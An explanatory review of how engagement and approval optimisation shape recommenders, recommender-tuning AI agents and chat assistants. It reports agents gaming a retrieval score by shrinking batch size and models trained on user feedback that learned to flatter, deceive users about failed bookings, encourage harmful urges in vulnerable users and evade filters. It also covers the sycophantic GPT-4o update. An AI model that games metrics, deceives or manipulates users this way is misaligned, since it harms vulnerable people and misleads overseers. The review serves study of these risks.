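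With selection, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The audience narrowed more quickly too, typically to a single type of user within a few hundred rounds. Compared with equally accurate networks without selection, networks under selection had changed their users more if their accuracy was above 60%, and less if it was lower. This suggests that, at least in this simulation, only fairly capable systems can take advantage of the incentive to change users.

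Krueger and colleagues describe the simulated news site as "an extremely crude representation of reality". They built the simulation so that its users change, so the experiment shows only that selection can make the change faster and larger. They also tried rotating the systems among environments so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This remedy worked in the game but not on the news site.

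### What counts as manipulation

A system with an incentive to change people may still be doing what they want when it changes them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises. The software would be useless if it had no effect on its students. The paper reviews existing definitions of manipulation and finds that incentive is one of four criteria they draw on, along with intent, covertness and harm.

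A system meets the incentive criterion if changing the person raises its reward in training. Intent is harder to apply to software. Carroll and colleagues ascribe it to a system that can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. Intent separates a regular strategy from an accident, such as a harmful recommendation that a system makes once while trying things at random. Covertness is how unaware people are of the way the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call the influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if they know but do not agree. Influence is harmful if the person would have been better off without it.

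On the strictest definition, a system manipulates its users if it changes them in a way that its training rewards, does so as a regular strategy, keeps them unaware of it and leaves them worse off. Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a definition, because each criterion has problems in some cases.

A music service's listeners might play familiar pop for 10 minutes per session. They might play jazz for only 8 minutes at first, but for 15 once they are used to it. A service that maximises listening over several weeks would therefore mix in some jazz, and after a while many listeners would love it.

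The service clearly has an incentive to change the user's tastes, since the figures are the same as those for content B. It also has intent, if Kasirzadeh and Evans's test is a fair guide to that. If tastes never changed, jazz would stay at 8 minutes and the service would not have learned to play it.

Whether a service changes listeners' tastes covertly depends on how it presents the music. A playlist labelled "Learn to like jazz" makes the aim clear. If the service adds the same songs to a mix called "Your favourites", listeners have no chance to agree or refuse. Most cases will fall between these two, because people know that an app recommends songs but not that it chooses them for their effect on future taste.

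Harm is the hardest of the four to judge. If any change from the listener's original taste counts as harm, the service harms the listener, but every good music teacher harms students in the same way. Carroll and colleagues discuss comparing the change with how tastes would have developed without the system, but somebody then has to decide whether that means with a random playlist, a competitor's app or no app. They also suggest asking people in advance how they would like to change, and afterwards whether they approve. Asking afterwards is the weaker check, because the change may have produced the approval.

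People might pay for this service if it were honestly labelled and they were willing to have their tastes changed. Without the label, it is covert influence, though it probably does no harm and would not be manipulation under the strict definition. But if the service introduced listeners to something they later wished they had never started, instead of jazz, it would still record 8 minutes followed by 15. A system that introduces people to jazz can have the same objective, training and data as one that hooks them on something they regret.

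### Toy simulations and real recommenders

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that the researchers wrote the rules for how users change. Real people may be harder to influence. Rohin Shah suspected that real recommenders mostly repeat what worked before instead of planning, and X's ranker, for example, does not plan. In their 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues conceded that the extent to which recommenders manipulate preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

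There is some indirect evidence from real platforms. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies have had to down-rank angry posts and clickbait, which would make sense if the recommenders had learned that such posts raise engagement. But the researchers add that angry posts may also spread because of how people share them or because more people write them.

Planning is no longer confined to simulations. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a test on 40 million users of a video platform, which compared reinforcement learning with a system that looked only one step ahead. The reinforcement learning system, which planned over a single session, increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%.

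Other companies plan further ahead. The Chinese video company Kuaishou used reinforcement learning to increase the long-term value of the relationship between viewers and the authors they watch. According to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), a two-month test on a fifth of Kuaishou's users raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper describes even a 0.02% gain as highly significant at Kuaishou's scale. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports a live test of a recommender for newly released shows that optimises for the minutes people will spend on a show over 60 days. It estimates this figure from early signs so it can act long before the 60 days are over.

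None of these tests shows that a recommender changed what people want. A system that plans ahead can also do better by varying what it shows, or by learning sooner what a user will stay with. Faster learning is the most likely explanation in *Impatient Bandits*, where the system shifted its recommendations towards shows that turned out to keep their audience.

A longer horizon can also be good for users. According to Carroll and colleagues, reducing clickbait was one of the original motives for optimising long-term measures. Suppose clickbait yields 12 minutes in the first session and 7 in each later one, because users feel cheated. It beats both content A and B over one session, but over three sessions it totals 26 minutes and comes last. The longer horizon gets rid of clickbait, but it also ranks B first, whether B is a good drama or a stream of complaints.

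Recommenders that do not plan may still end up showing content B because of how companies choose between versions. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of its software to two random groups of users and keeps the version with the better results. A version that shows content A wins if the test lasts for one session, but a version that shows content B wins if it lasts for three. The length of the test therefore acts as a planning horizon, whatever horizon the software has. Users normally stay with one version throughout the test, so each version's results include the effects of any changes it makes to them. Krueger and colleagues rotated their systems to prevent this.

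Companies do run such tests for weeks or months. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes one at Pinterest, where people collect images. The company tried a new model on 1.5% of its home feed traffic for three to four weeks and measured time spent and the number of daily, weekly and monthly active users. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports an earlier Pinterest test, with about 12 million users in each group, that measured over two months how often people returned to images they had saved. The new version raised clicks on saved images by about 1%, and the increase was larger when clicks were counted over seven days than on the same day only.

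*AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that suggests search terms on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Its developers update the model every day by reinforcement learning, using a short-term reward based on clicks. They then tested the whole system for thirty days and found that seven-day retention rose by 3.73%. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning of this kind could push even systems that optimise for short-term rewards towards manipulative strategies that work in the long run.

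The strength of this push is uncertain. In Krueger and colleagues' game, selection needed large populations and short intervals to produce cooperation, whereas a company typically compares a few versions for weeks at a time. If the versions differed only at random, such slow selection would probably achieve little. But engineers design new versions to raise retention, so they do not have to wait for a successful one to arise by chance.

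Finding out whether a winning version serves its users better or changes them would require measuring what they want before and after the test, not only how much they watch. Outsiders can rarely do this because the companies control the systems and the data. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a company that found its own recommender manipulating people would damage itself by publishing the result, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such manipulation doesn't happen.

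## AI agents that now design and tune recommender systems

AI agents now help engineers design new versions of a recommender to raise retention. An agent here is a language model that can run programs and act on the results over many steps. It proposes a change to the recommender, writes the code, trains the new version and measures how well it performs. This is the most direct way for a capable AI system to inherit a recommender's objective, because the company assigns it that objective as a task.

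Google, Meta, Kuaishou, Alibaba and the games company NetEase all described such agents in 2026. Their own staff wrote the papers and ran the live tests, so the live results below are self-reported.

### YouTube's two nested problems

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on Google's Gemini models that redesign the ranker on YouTube's watch page. The ranker uses reinforcement learning to estimate the long-term value of showing videos in a given order. A reward calculated from what users do in a session defines that value.

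Wang and colleagues treat the work as two problems, one inside the other. Here θ stands for the ranker's parameters, which training adjusts, and Φ for the design that engineers choose before training. Φ includes the training algorithm, the network structure and the reward definition.

Inner problem: for a given Φ, find the θ with the lowest prediction error on logged data.

Outer problem: find the Φ whose trained ranker achieves the best live metrics, within a limit on cost.

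A computer can solve the inner problem in hours, but the outer problem requires live users and takes days or weeks because the metrics are slow and noisy. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other. If the reward is badly chosen, a ranker can get better at predicting it while users become less satisfied.

Human researchers used to work on the outer problem by trial and error, but Google has now given it to AI agents. In an ordinary recommender, people define the reward and the software maximises it. In Google's system, the agents can also rewrite the reward, and people define only the live metrics it is meant to improve.

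### A fast agent and a slow agent

Two agents divide the outer problem and share a journal of past designs and their results. The offline agent runs every five minutes. It proposes designs, trains them on the latest day's data and scores them without showing them to any user. The online agent runs once a day. It ranks the designs in the journal, starts live experiments with the most promising ones, collects the metrics and shuts down experiments that no longer look worthwhile.

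The offline agent has three specialised roles, covering the training algorithm, the network's structure and the reward. Wang and colleagues separated them because a single model given the whole codebase began to make things up at around 400,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Each role changes about ten lines of a roughly 1,000-line model definition.

A new training algorithm or network structure is easy to score by its prediction error, but a new reward is harder to score because it can change what the ranker has to predict. Predicting only clicks is easier than predicting both clicks and satisfaction, so a ranker that predicts only clicks would have lower error even if its recommendations were worse.

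In the reward role, the agent first searches the user logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer. It then writes a new reward formula and starts training a ranker on it. Finally, it checks how closely the ranker's predictions match some behaviour that Google values, such as long watches, retention or repeat viewing, all of which are measures of engagement. A reward that captured what users want on reflection but predicted long watches poorly would probably score badly at this stage and never reach a live test.

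### The reward that the agents found

The agents had about a hundred signals to choose from, among them watch time, survey answers and retention. The formula they arrived at beat the one that engineers had written:

New reward = new factor × (factor A + factor B) × expression C

The old reward was the same formula without the new factor, which reflects whether the user is "actively engaging with content on the site". The factor starts at 1 and falls towards a minimum as some quantity rises. If it falls to 0.6, a video that used to earn 10 points earns 6. Google has not published what the quantity is. It may be the number of seconds without a tap or a scroll, but that is a guess. If the guess is right, the factor could stop the ranker from being rewarded for videos that play when nobody is watching, which would be an improvement, but it could also favour videos that keep people tapping.

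The table gives the main changes that the agents found for the watch page and their effects in live tests.

| Change | Effect on the YouTube-wide metric | Effect on the watch-page metric |
|---|---|---|
| New training algorithm | +0.06% | +0.12% |
| New network structure | +0.06% | +0.14% |
| Refinement of that structure | −0.02% (not significant) | +0.12% |
| New reward formula | +0.05% | +0.17% |
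| New settings for an existing reward | +0.05% | +0.21% |

Gains in a mature recommender are usually this small. On the YouTube-wide metric, the agents' improvements beat, on average, 64% of the launches that engineers had made by hand in the previous six months. On the narrower metric, they beat 73%. Engineers had tried for several months to find the reward settings in the last row and failed. The online agent found them in two weeks by experimenting on live users, without any offline score.

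Wang and colleagues describe the ultimate goal as long-term user satisfaction, but they don't name the live metrics, which they call "north star business metrics" and list only by number in their published prompts. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the new reward made people more satisfied or kept them watching longer. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user with two selves, satisfaction and watch time can move in opposite directions.

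In this system, engineers only give the offline agent an initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. In between, the agents run about a hundred experiments a week, up from between one and ten before, and the language model cost about $20,000 over six months. The online agent's prompt also includes a guardrail against letting a certain metric rise by more than 1%. As published, the guardrail is only an instruction that the language model might not follow, so the system relies heavily on the engineers' final review.

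### RecEvolve and the value of watch time

A second Google system works on retrieval, the step before ranking, with a model that matches users to items much as X's does. Pan, Rungta and colleagues (2026) report in *RecEvolve* that their agents completed 41 training experiments on this model in about two days, running five at a time. The agents kept a change only if it raised accuracy by at least a set margin and left the other metrics above their thresholds. Each accepted change became part of the baseline for the next experiment.

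Pan and colleagues measured accuracy with NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of the list. The score rose from 0.480 to 0.575, or about 20%. The largest single gain, 10.7%, came from giving more weight in training to videos that people had watched for longer. The agents later based this weight on the square root of watch time instead of its logarithm, so sixteen minutes of watching counts four times as much as one minute.

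The agents were tasked with raising an accuracy score and arrived at a classic engagement proxy. Pan and colleagues credit the system with discovering it, but the agents also had a store of expert knowledge about recommenders and could take ideas from engineers or published research. A new AI system can therefore inherit a technique from the literature as well as from an older model's parameters or data.

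In a live test, the resulting model raised "user satisfaction" by 3.77% and the amount of unique content by 7.44%, and it cut the discovery time for new items by 16.5%. If these figures reflect what users value, the agents improved the service. But Pan and colleagues do not define user satisfaction, and they list it among "key engagement and content metrics". They also do not report the size or length of the test.

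### The batch-size exploit

In a separate session, RecEvolve's agents raised the retrieval model's score by making its task easier. The model learns by picking out the item a user chose from among the other items in the same batch of training examples. The agents cut the batch from about 8,000 examples to about 1,000, which left far fewer wrong items to rule out. The scores rose, but the model was no better at predicting what users would choose. Engineers noticed and went back to the earlier version.

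Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. The batch-size trick was fairly easy to catch. An engineer who knows the method can see that a smaller batch makes the test easier, and a live test would probably have shown no benefit. A change that raised watch time by altering what users want would be harder to catch, because watch time would also rise in the live test.

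Pan and colleagues saw a related tendency when they shortened the training runs. The agents chose very aggressive learning rates, which bring quick progress within a short run. Like a company that picks winners by A/B test, the agents favoured whatever did best during the evaluation period.

### Meta's three-day cycle

Google's agents redesign models that then need training. Meta's agent adjusts a recommender while it is running. Azhar, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, give it the following problem in each cycle t:

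Choose settings s to maximise engagement Jₜ(s), subject to cost cₜ(s) ≤ B

B is a fixed operating budget. The t matters because the best settings change as users and content keep changing, so the agent has to keep tuning.

Each cycle lasts three days. The agent reviews how each part of the recommender has performed, estimates the effect of its last change, checks its records of the last three cycles and proposes new settings. If the proposal would exceed the budget, a conventional optimisation program adjusts it. This is a firmer safeguard than an instruction in a prompt, because the language model cannot override it.

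Azhar and colleagues first used the agent on a video service that gathers candidates from several sources, each with a share of a fixed retrieval budget. The agent's first proposal raised watch time slightly, but its second overcorrected and had no measurable effect. After several more cycles, a test on millions of users showed 0.16% more viewing sessions (visits to the app with at least one video view) and 0.15% more total watch time, with no increase in serving cost.

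The agent then set separate budgets for different groups of users. For new users with little viewing history, it relied more on sources that choose videos based on their content and the user's current context. This group's viewing sessions rose by 0.23%, which could be because the suggestions were better or because they were harder to resist.

On another service, Meta used the same system to save computing power without reducing engagement. The agent saved millions of dollars a year in the first round and increased the savings by 44% in the second, without measurably changing engagement.

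The three-day cycle probably limits how well this agent could learn to exploit slow changes in users. If a change of settings helped only after a month, the agent would have trouble linking the benefit to that change. But Azhar and colleagues chose three days only as a sensible default, and they are already looking into other lengths.

The agent applies its changes directly to the live recommender while a person watches their effects. Azhar and colleagues plan to gradually replace this supervision with automated guardrails as they gain confidence in the agent. They list feasibility checks, limits on the size of each change and unspecified "safety constraints". The first two can prevent overspending and sudden jumps, but they cannot detect whether people are glad of the extra sessions.

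### Guardrails with and without a price

Two Chinese companies have published more detail on how they handle an agent's idea that helps one metric and harms another. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes the agents that NetEase uses on DASHEN, its app for gaming communities. Engineers set the objective, the evaluation and a list of protected metrics, and the agents may not edit any of them. The system's rules require it to reject any change that harms a protected metric by more than a fixed amount, however much the main score improves. Engineers then decide which of the remaining changes to test live and which of those to release to all users.

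Kuaishou's system, described in *AgentX* (2026), has more flexible guardrails. Severe harm to a guardrail metric blocks a change, but moderate harm sends it to human review, where it can still pass if the gain is "large enough to justify the externality". Kuaishou wants to avoid rejecting good ideas because of noise in a single metric, which is reasonable, but the rule also means that a moderately harmful change can pass if it increases engagement enough. According to the paper, three agent workers turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes within three weeks and raised the time that users spend in the app by 0.561%.

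Both approaches protect only what someone has chosen to measure. A company could add time that users regret spending to its list of protected metrics, but the agents would not add it on their own.

### What the agents still do badly

*AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents outside the companies. Agents based on three language models each had a working recommender, one graphics processor and twelve hours to improve the recommender without internet access. They beat the starting point in 35 of 42 combinations of task and agent, and the average improvement across all 42 was 16.1%. The gains averaged 29.2% on a newer type of recommender but only 3.1% on click prediction, where engineers had already found most of the easy improvements.

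Most of this was routine engineering. Of 4,425 experiments, 59% combined the predictions of several models and 26% adjusted numerical settings. Only 1% changed the recommender's training objective. When the researchers supplied ideas from published papers and winning competition entries, one agent did 13% better on average than with its own ideas.

The 1% figure describes what agents tend to do when free to try anything, so it doesn't show that they will leave rewards alone. YouTube's system includes a role specifically for rewriting the reward. Wang and colleagues noticed the same preference for small adjustments and countered it by telling the agents to balance "exploration, exploitation, and innovation".

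More worryingly, when a single model had to handle both search and recommendation, five of the seven agents made the model worse overall, apparently because improving one function often worsened the other. An operator who asks an agent to balance engagement against users' well-being would be giving it a similar problem.

Agents can also accept changes that scored well only by chance. NetEase's system accepted a change after a single offline run if the score rose by a fixed margin, and that margin was smaller than the typical spread of results between experiments. Each accepted change became part of the baseline for later experiments, so chance gains could accumulate and look like steady improvement. Zhang and colleagues cannot say how often this happened, because their records do not include enough repeated runs.

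Some of these weaknesses may fade as language models improve. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro found clearly better training settings than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Access to past results mattered at least as much, since Pro without that access did slightly worse than Flash.

### An assigned goal

These agents inherit a recommender's objective only in the sense that they are told to pursue it, as an employee might be. Azhar and colleagues state that the operator sets both the objective and the budget. Their agent pursued engagement on one service and lower costs on another. At Alibaba, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *EvoRec*) used a similar loop on an advertising recommender and judged the result by advertising revenue and click rate, which rose by 1.85% and 1.02% respectively in a seven-day test.

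The language model in such a loop can also be replaced. Mu and colleagues ran theirs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and reached the same conclusions when they repeated the work with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-MAX. NetEase moved its routine work from Claude models to cheaper ones from DeepSeek. The objective stayed the same when the model changed, so it evidently comes from the prompts, metrics and acceptance rules around the model. The same Claude model would not apply YouTube's reward function when helping somebody plan a holiday. These papers are therefore no evidence that advanced AI has a disposition to maximise engagement.

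This is encouraging, because an operator could give the same agents a better target. But changing the prompt would not be enough, because such a loop needs a metric that it can measure easily and often. Engagement meets that requirement much better than users' opinions, a month later, of how they spent an evening.

Training could also turn an agent's assigned goal into a learned one. Meta's agent improves by reading records of its past decisions, and its parameters stay the same. Kuaishou plans to go further, and *AgentX* describes the records of its agents' work as data for training the underlying language models too. Live tests determine which of the agents' changes count as successes. If Kuaishou trained a model to imitate the successful attempts, the model might learn to look for whatever keeps people in the app, even when nobody had asked it to. The current version only rewrites the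 agents' instructions, so this remains hypothetical.

The agents may also strengthen selection through repeated tests. In Krueger and colleagues' game, selection needed large populations and short intervals, and a hundred experiments a week and a three-day cycle come somewhat closer to those conditions. But many of YouTube's experiments probably never reach live users, and only live tests can reward a system for changing its users.

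### Whether a recommender could itself become general

The mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang goes further than Vendrov and argues that YouTube's algorithm is already fairly general. It handles sound, images and text, and it learns preferences, writes captions, translates, recommends and plans. He also regards it as a simple example of a manipulative algorithm. If people who click on addictive videos tend to stay longer, the algorithm will learn to recommend such videos, even if it only learns from past examples and does no planning.

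An engineer who used to work on music recommendations at a large technology company gives a very different account. He says the recommender fed many hand-made signals into a small neural network, which predicted several kinds of engagement, and a formula written by data scientists combined the predictions. His colleagues tested every adjustment on users and worked hard to understand the system's inner workings. He considers such a system practically transparent compared with language models, and says only the social side effects of maximising engagement were hard to predict.

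The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Hoang's point about addictive videos doesn't require a general system, and the engineer's remark about side effects is compatible with it. On generality, the engineer is more convincing. A company can run programs that caption, translate and recommend even if none of them can take on a new kind of task. The ranker that Wang and colleagues describe does a single job, and its reward is a formula a person can read. The engineer's description is a few years old, though, and some rankers, including X's, now use the same network design as language models.

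So far, the general abilities have come from outside the recommender. Google used Gemini, which could already write code, to work on YouTube's ranker, rather than extending the ranker itself to write code. As a result, a reward formula that engineers can read may now contain a factor that none of them thought of, chosen because it raised a metric.

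## Assistants trained on their users' approval

An AI agent that redesigns a feed pursues engagement because its operator tells it to. An assistant could end up pursuing something similar without being told to, if its developer trains it on how users react. It also has more room to please users than a recommender, which can only choose among existing posts, because it writes each reply for one person, who has often just described a problem.

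A thumbs up records a user's approval of a single reply, whereas long chats and return visits are forms of engagement. Training an assistant on approval rewards different behaviour from training it on engagement.

### A chatbot with a ranker

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) described a system halfway between a feed and an assistant. The team tested it at Chai Research, whose app offers chats with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. For each message from a user, a language model wrote four replies. A smaller model, the reward model, scored them, much as X's ranker scores a few thousand posts, and the app showed the user the reply with the highest score. The language model's parameters stayed the same.

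The reward model learned from millions of records of earlier chats. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user answered it and as bad if it was the last one in the chat, even if the user left because it had fully answered their question.

Chai's users could also tap a retry button to ask for a different reply. The researchers trained a second reward model to avoid replies that users would retry, and a third to do both. They gave each version of the chatbot to a separate group of new users for thirty days. The table compares these groups with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

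| What the reward model looked for | Average chat length | Users who came back on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the chat | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not tap "retry" | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one with the longest chats brought back the fewest users. Tapping "retry" is a sign of dissatisfaction, so avoiding retries is closer to seeking approval than prolonging the chat is. Avoiding retries also increased return visits twice as much.

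In a separate test of explicit approval, choosing the replies most likely to earn four stars out of four lengthened chats by only 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. One reason may be that 84% of rated replies got four stars, so the top rating carried little information. Avoiding replies likely to earn one star worked better, lengthening chats by 8.7%.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk for longer to a chatbot they enjoy. Kleinberg and colleagues questioned this assumption with their model of a user with two selves, and users in the Chai tests were not asked whether the extra time had been worth it. Irvine and colleagues planned to go further and retrain the chatbot itself on engagement signals.

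### Learning from simulated thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a language model learns when developers retrain it on users' approval. The experiments used simulated users, because deploying such a model to real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. Most started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already undergone safety training. The table describes the four settings.

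| Setting | Situation | What the simulated user rates highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Support for the urge | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this | Replies that do not mention the error | Claim that the booking went through, cast doubt on the plan, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
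| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The rest of the chat, if they have tried it and had a good experience | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written about 130,000 opening situations. In each round of training, the assistant replied to a sample of them, and a model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth a thumbs down.

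An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. It suits real products because users don't have to compare two answers to the same question. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

At the start, the model mostly behaved well, but it behaved badly in some of the advice conversations and tended to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds of training it had picked up the harmful behaviours, which became more extreme as training went on. In one example, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wonders about taking medicine from work and selling it to buy tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing. Google's Gemma 2 models, up to three times the size of the Llama model, also became more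 harmful after the same training.

These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the harm did not require the assistant to plan far ahead. Some users already wanted the assistant to say yes, or could not see what it had done, and that was enough to cause the harm.

### When two users in a hundred are vulnerable

Most people would not approve of a chatbot encouraging them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which most users rewarded sensible advice and a few rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

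A calculation with made-up numbers shows why this gets higher ratings. Suppose ordinary users rate sensible advice 8 and encouragement 3, while vulnerable users rate the advice 4 and the encouragement 9.

| Strategy | Average rating with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 3.12 |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 8.02 |

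If the assistant encouraged every user, its ratings would fall sharply. Encouraging only the vulnerable users raises the average rating by a tenth of a point, so a company that tracked only the average would think its product had improved slightly.

The model could identify these users from a short profile attached to each conversation. Some profiles described the user as gullible. This hint seems unfair, so the researchers tried other cues with a population in which half the users were vulnerable. When the only difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to judge from the rest of the conversation, it behaved harmfully with 75% of vulnerable users and 20%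 of the others.

Paid raters are harder to exploit individually than users, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user who rates an answer has already revealed a good deal about themselves in their messages, and a memory feature adds to this information.

The main weakness of the study is that language models played all the users. Williams and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for harmful choices to reliably turn out well for the user. The study therefore doesn't show how often real training would produce such behaviour. But its findings don't depend on most people resembling the simulated users, and very likely at least one user in fifty sometimes rewards a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear.

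### Tests and safeguards that failed

Standard tests barely detected the change. Williams and colleagues used two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another, and the other checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it. Even models trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored about the same as before, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original. Test questions about poems do not contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so a good score is weak evidence that a model lacks it.

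The researchers then tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, making up as much as three quarters of the data. This did little to stop the model from encouraging harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the test scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The researchers also had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it changed the kind of deception. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filtering model could see the failed tool calls and had been warned specifically about hidden errors, yet it failed to remove many of these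 conversations.

In the therapy and politics settings, the assistant became harmful even though the filter caught most of the openly harmful replies. It had trained only on borderline replies that passed the filter. Presumably the more encouraging of these earned better ratings, and the assistant went further in that direction than any of its training examples.

When the researchers asked the trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence about intent, because such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. But it suggests that a developer could not rely on the model's own explanations to find the problem.

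### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users of its chatbot ChatGPT, which then used a model called GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour, much as the weights in X's formula shape a feed.

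On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update that added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also included changes to the model's memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI has not published how it weights or combines the signals. A simple weighted average with invented scores shows how a new signal can reverse a choice even if the primary signal stays the same.

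| Reply | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

With these scores, the flattering reply scores highest overall once thumbs count for more than about 43% of the total. Below that level, the primary signal is strong enough to prevent this, and the thumbs data may only help, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

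The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one of the user-reported examples in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and in A/B tests the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who chat with each new model to get a feel for it, thought its behaviour was "slightly" off. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

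The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not fully explain the sycophancy. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and noted that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Georgetown Law also quotes an OpenAI model designer who blamed the standing instructions released with the update. Still, OpenAI named user feedback as a likely contributor even though it had reason to play down a fault in its training method.

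### What return visits had to do with it

The New York Times later published an investigation that gives engagement a much larger role. According to a summary by the news site The Decoder, the share of users who returned each day and each week had become a key measure of ChatGPT's success. In A/B tests, a version called "HH" internally did best because its users returned more often. The staff responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, but managers released it anyway.

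OpenAI's own accounts confirm part of this.

| Question | OpenAI's accounts | The New York Times, as summarised by The Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| What did the A/B tests show? | Users seemed to like the model; the metrics included thumbs, side-by-side comparisons and "usage patterns" | Users came back more often |
| What did the testers object to? | Tone and style; nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy | Sycophancy |
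| Why did OpenAI release the update? | Positive signals from the users who tried it | To put engagement first |

The phrase "usage patterns" could include return visits, but OpenAI has not confirmed that return visits were decisive. The two accounts contradict each other about the testers' warning but are otherwise compatible. If both are right on the other points, users influenced the model twice. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings shaped it during training, and their return visits then helped it beat other versions in A/B tests. Recommenders are selected in the same way.

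In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". Whether that helps depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. Flattery should score badly if OpenAI asks people a month later whether the advice was any good, but it might score well if OpenAI counts how many of them still use ChatGPT. Georgetown Law noted that by July 2025 OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

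According to The Decoder, the commercial pressure continued in October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT declared an internal emergency because of competition and the company aimed to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show how serious the possible harm is, but not how often the chatbot caused a crisis or whether engagement metrics were responsible.

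### Measuring sycophancy

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was less flattering, but it and its competitors were still sycophantic by human standards. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others with human advisers. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or wanted to do 49% more often than people did.

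One part of the comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The Decoder describes one case in which somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

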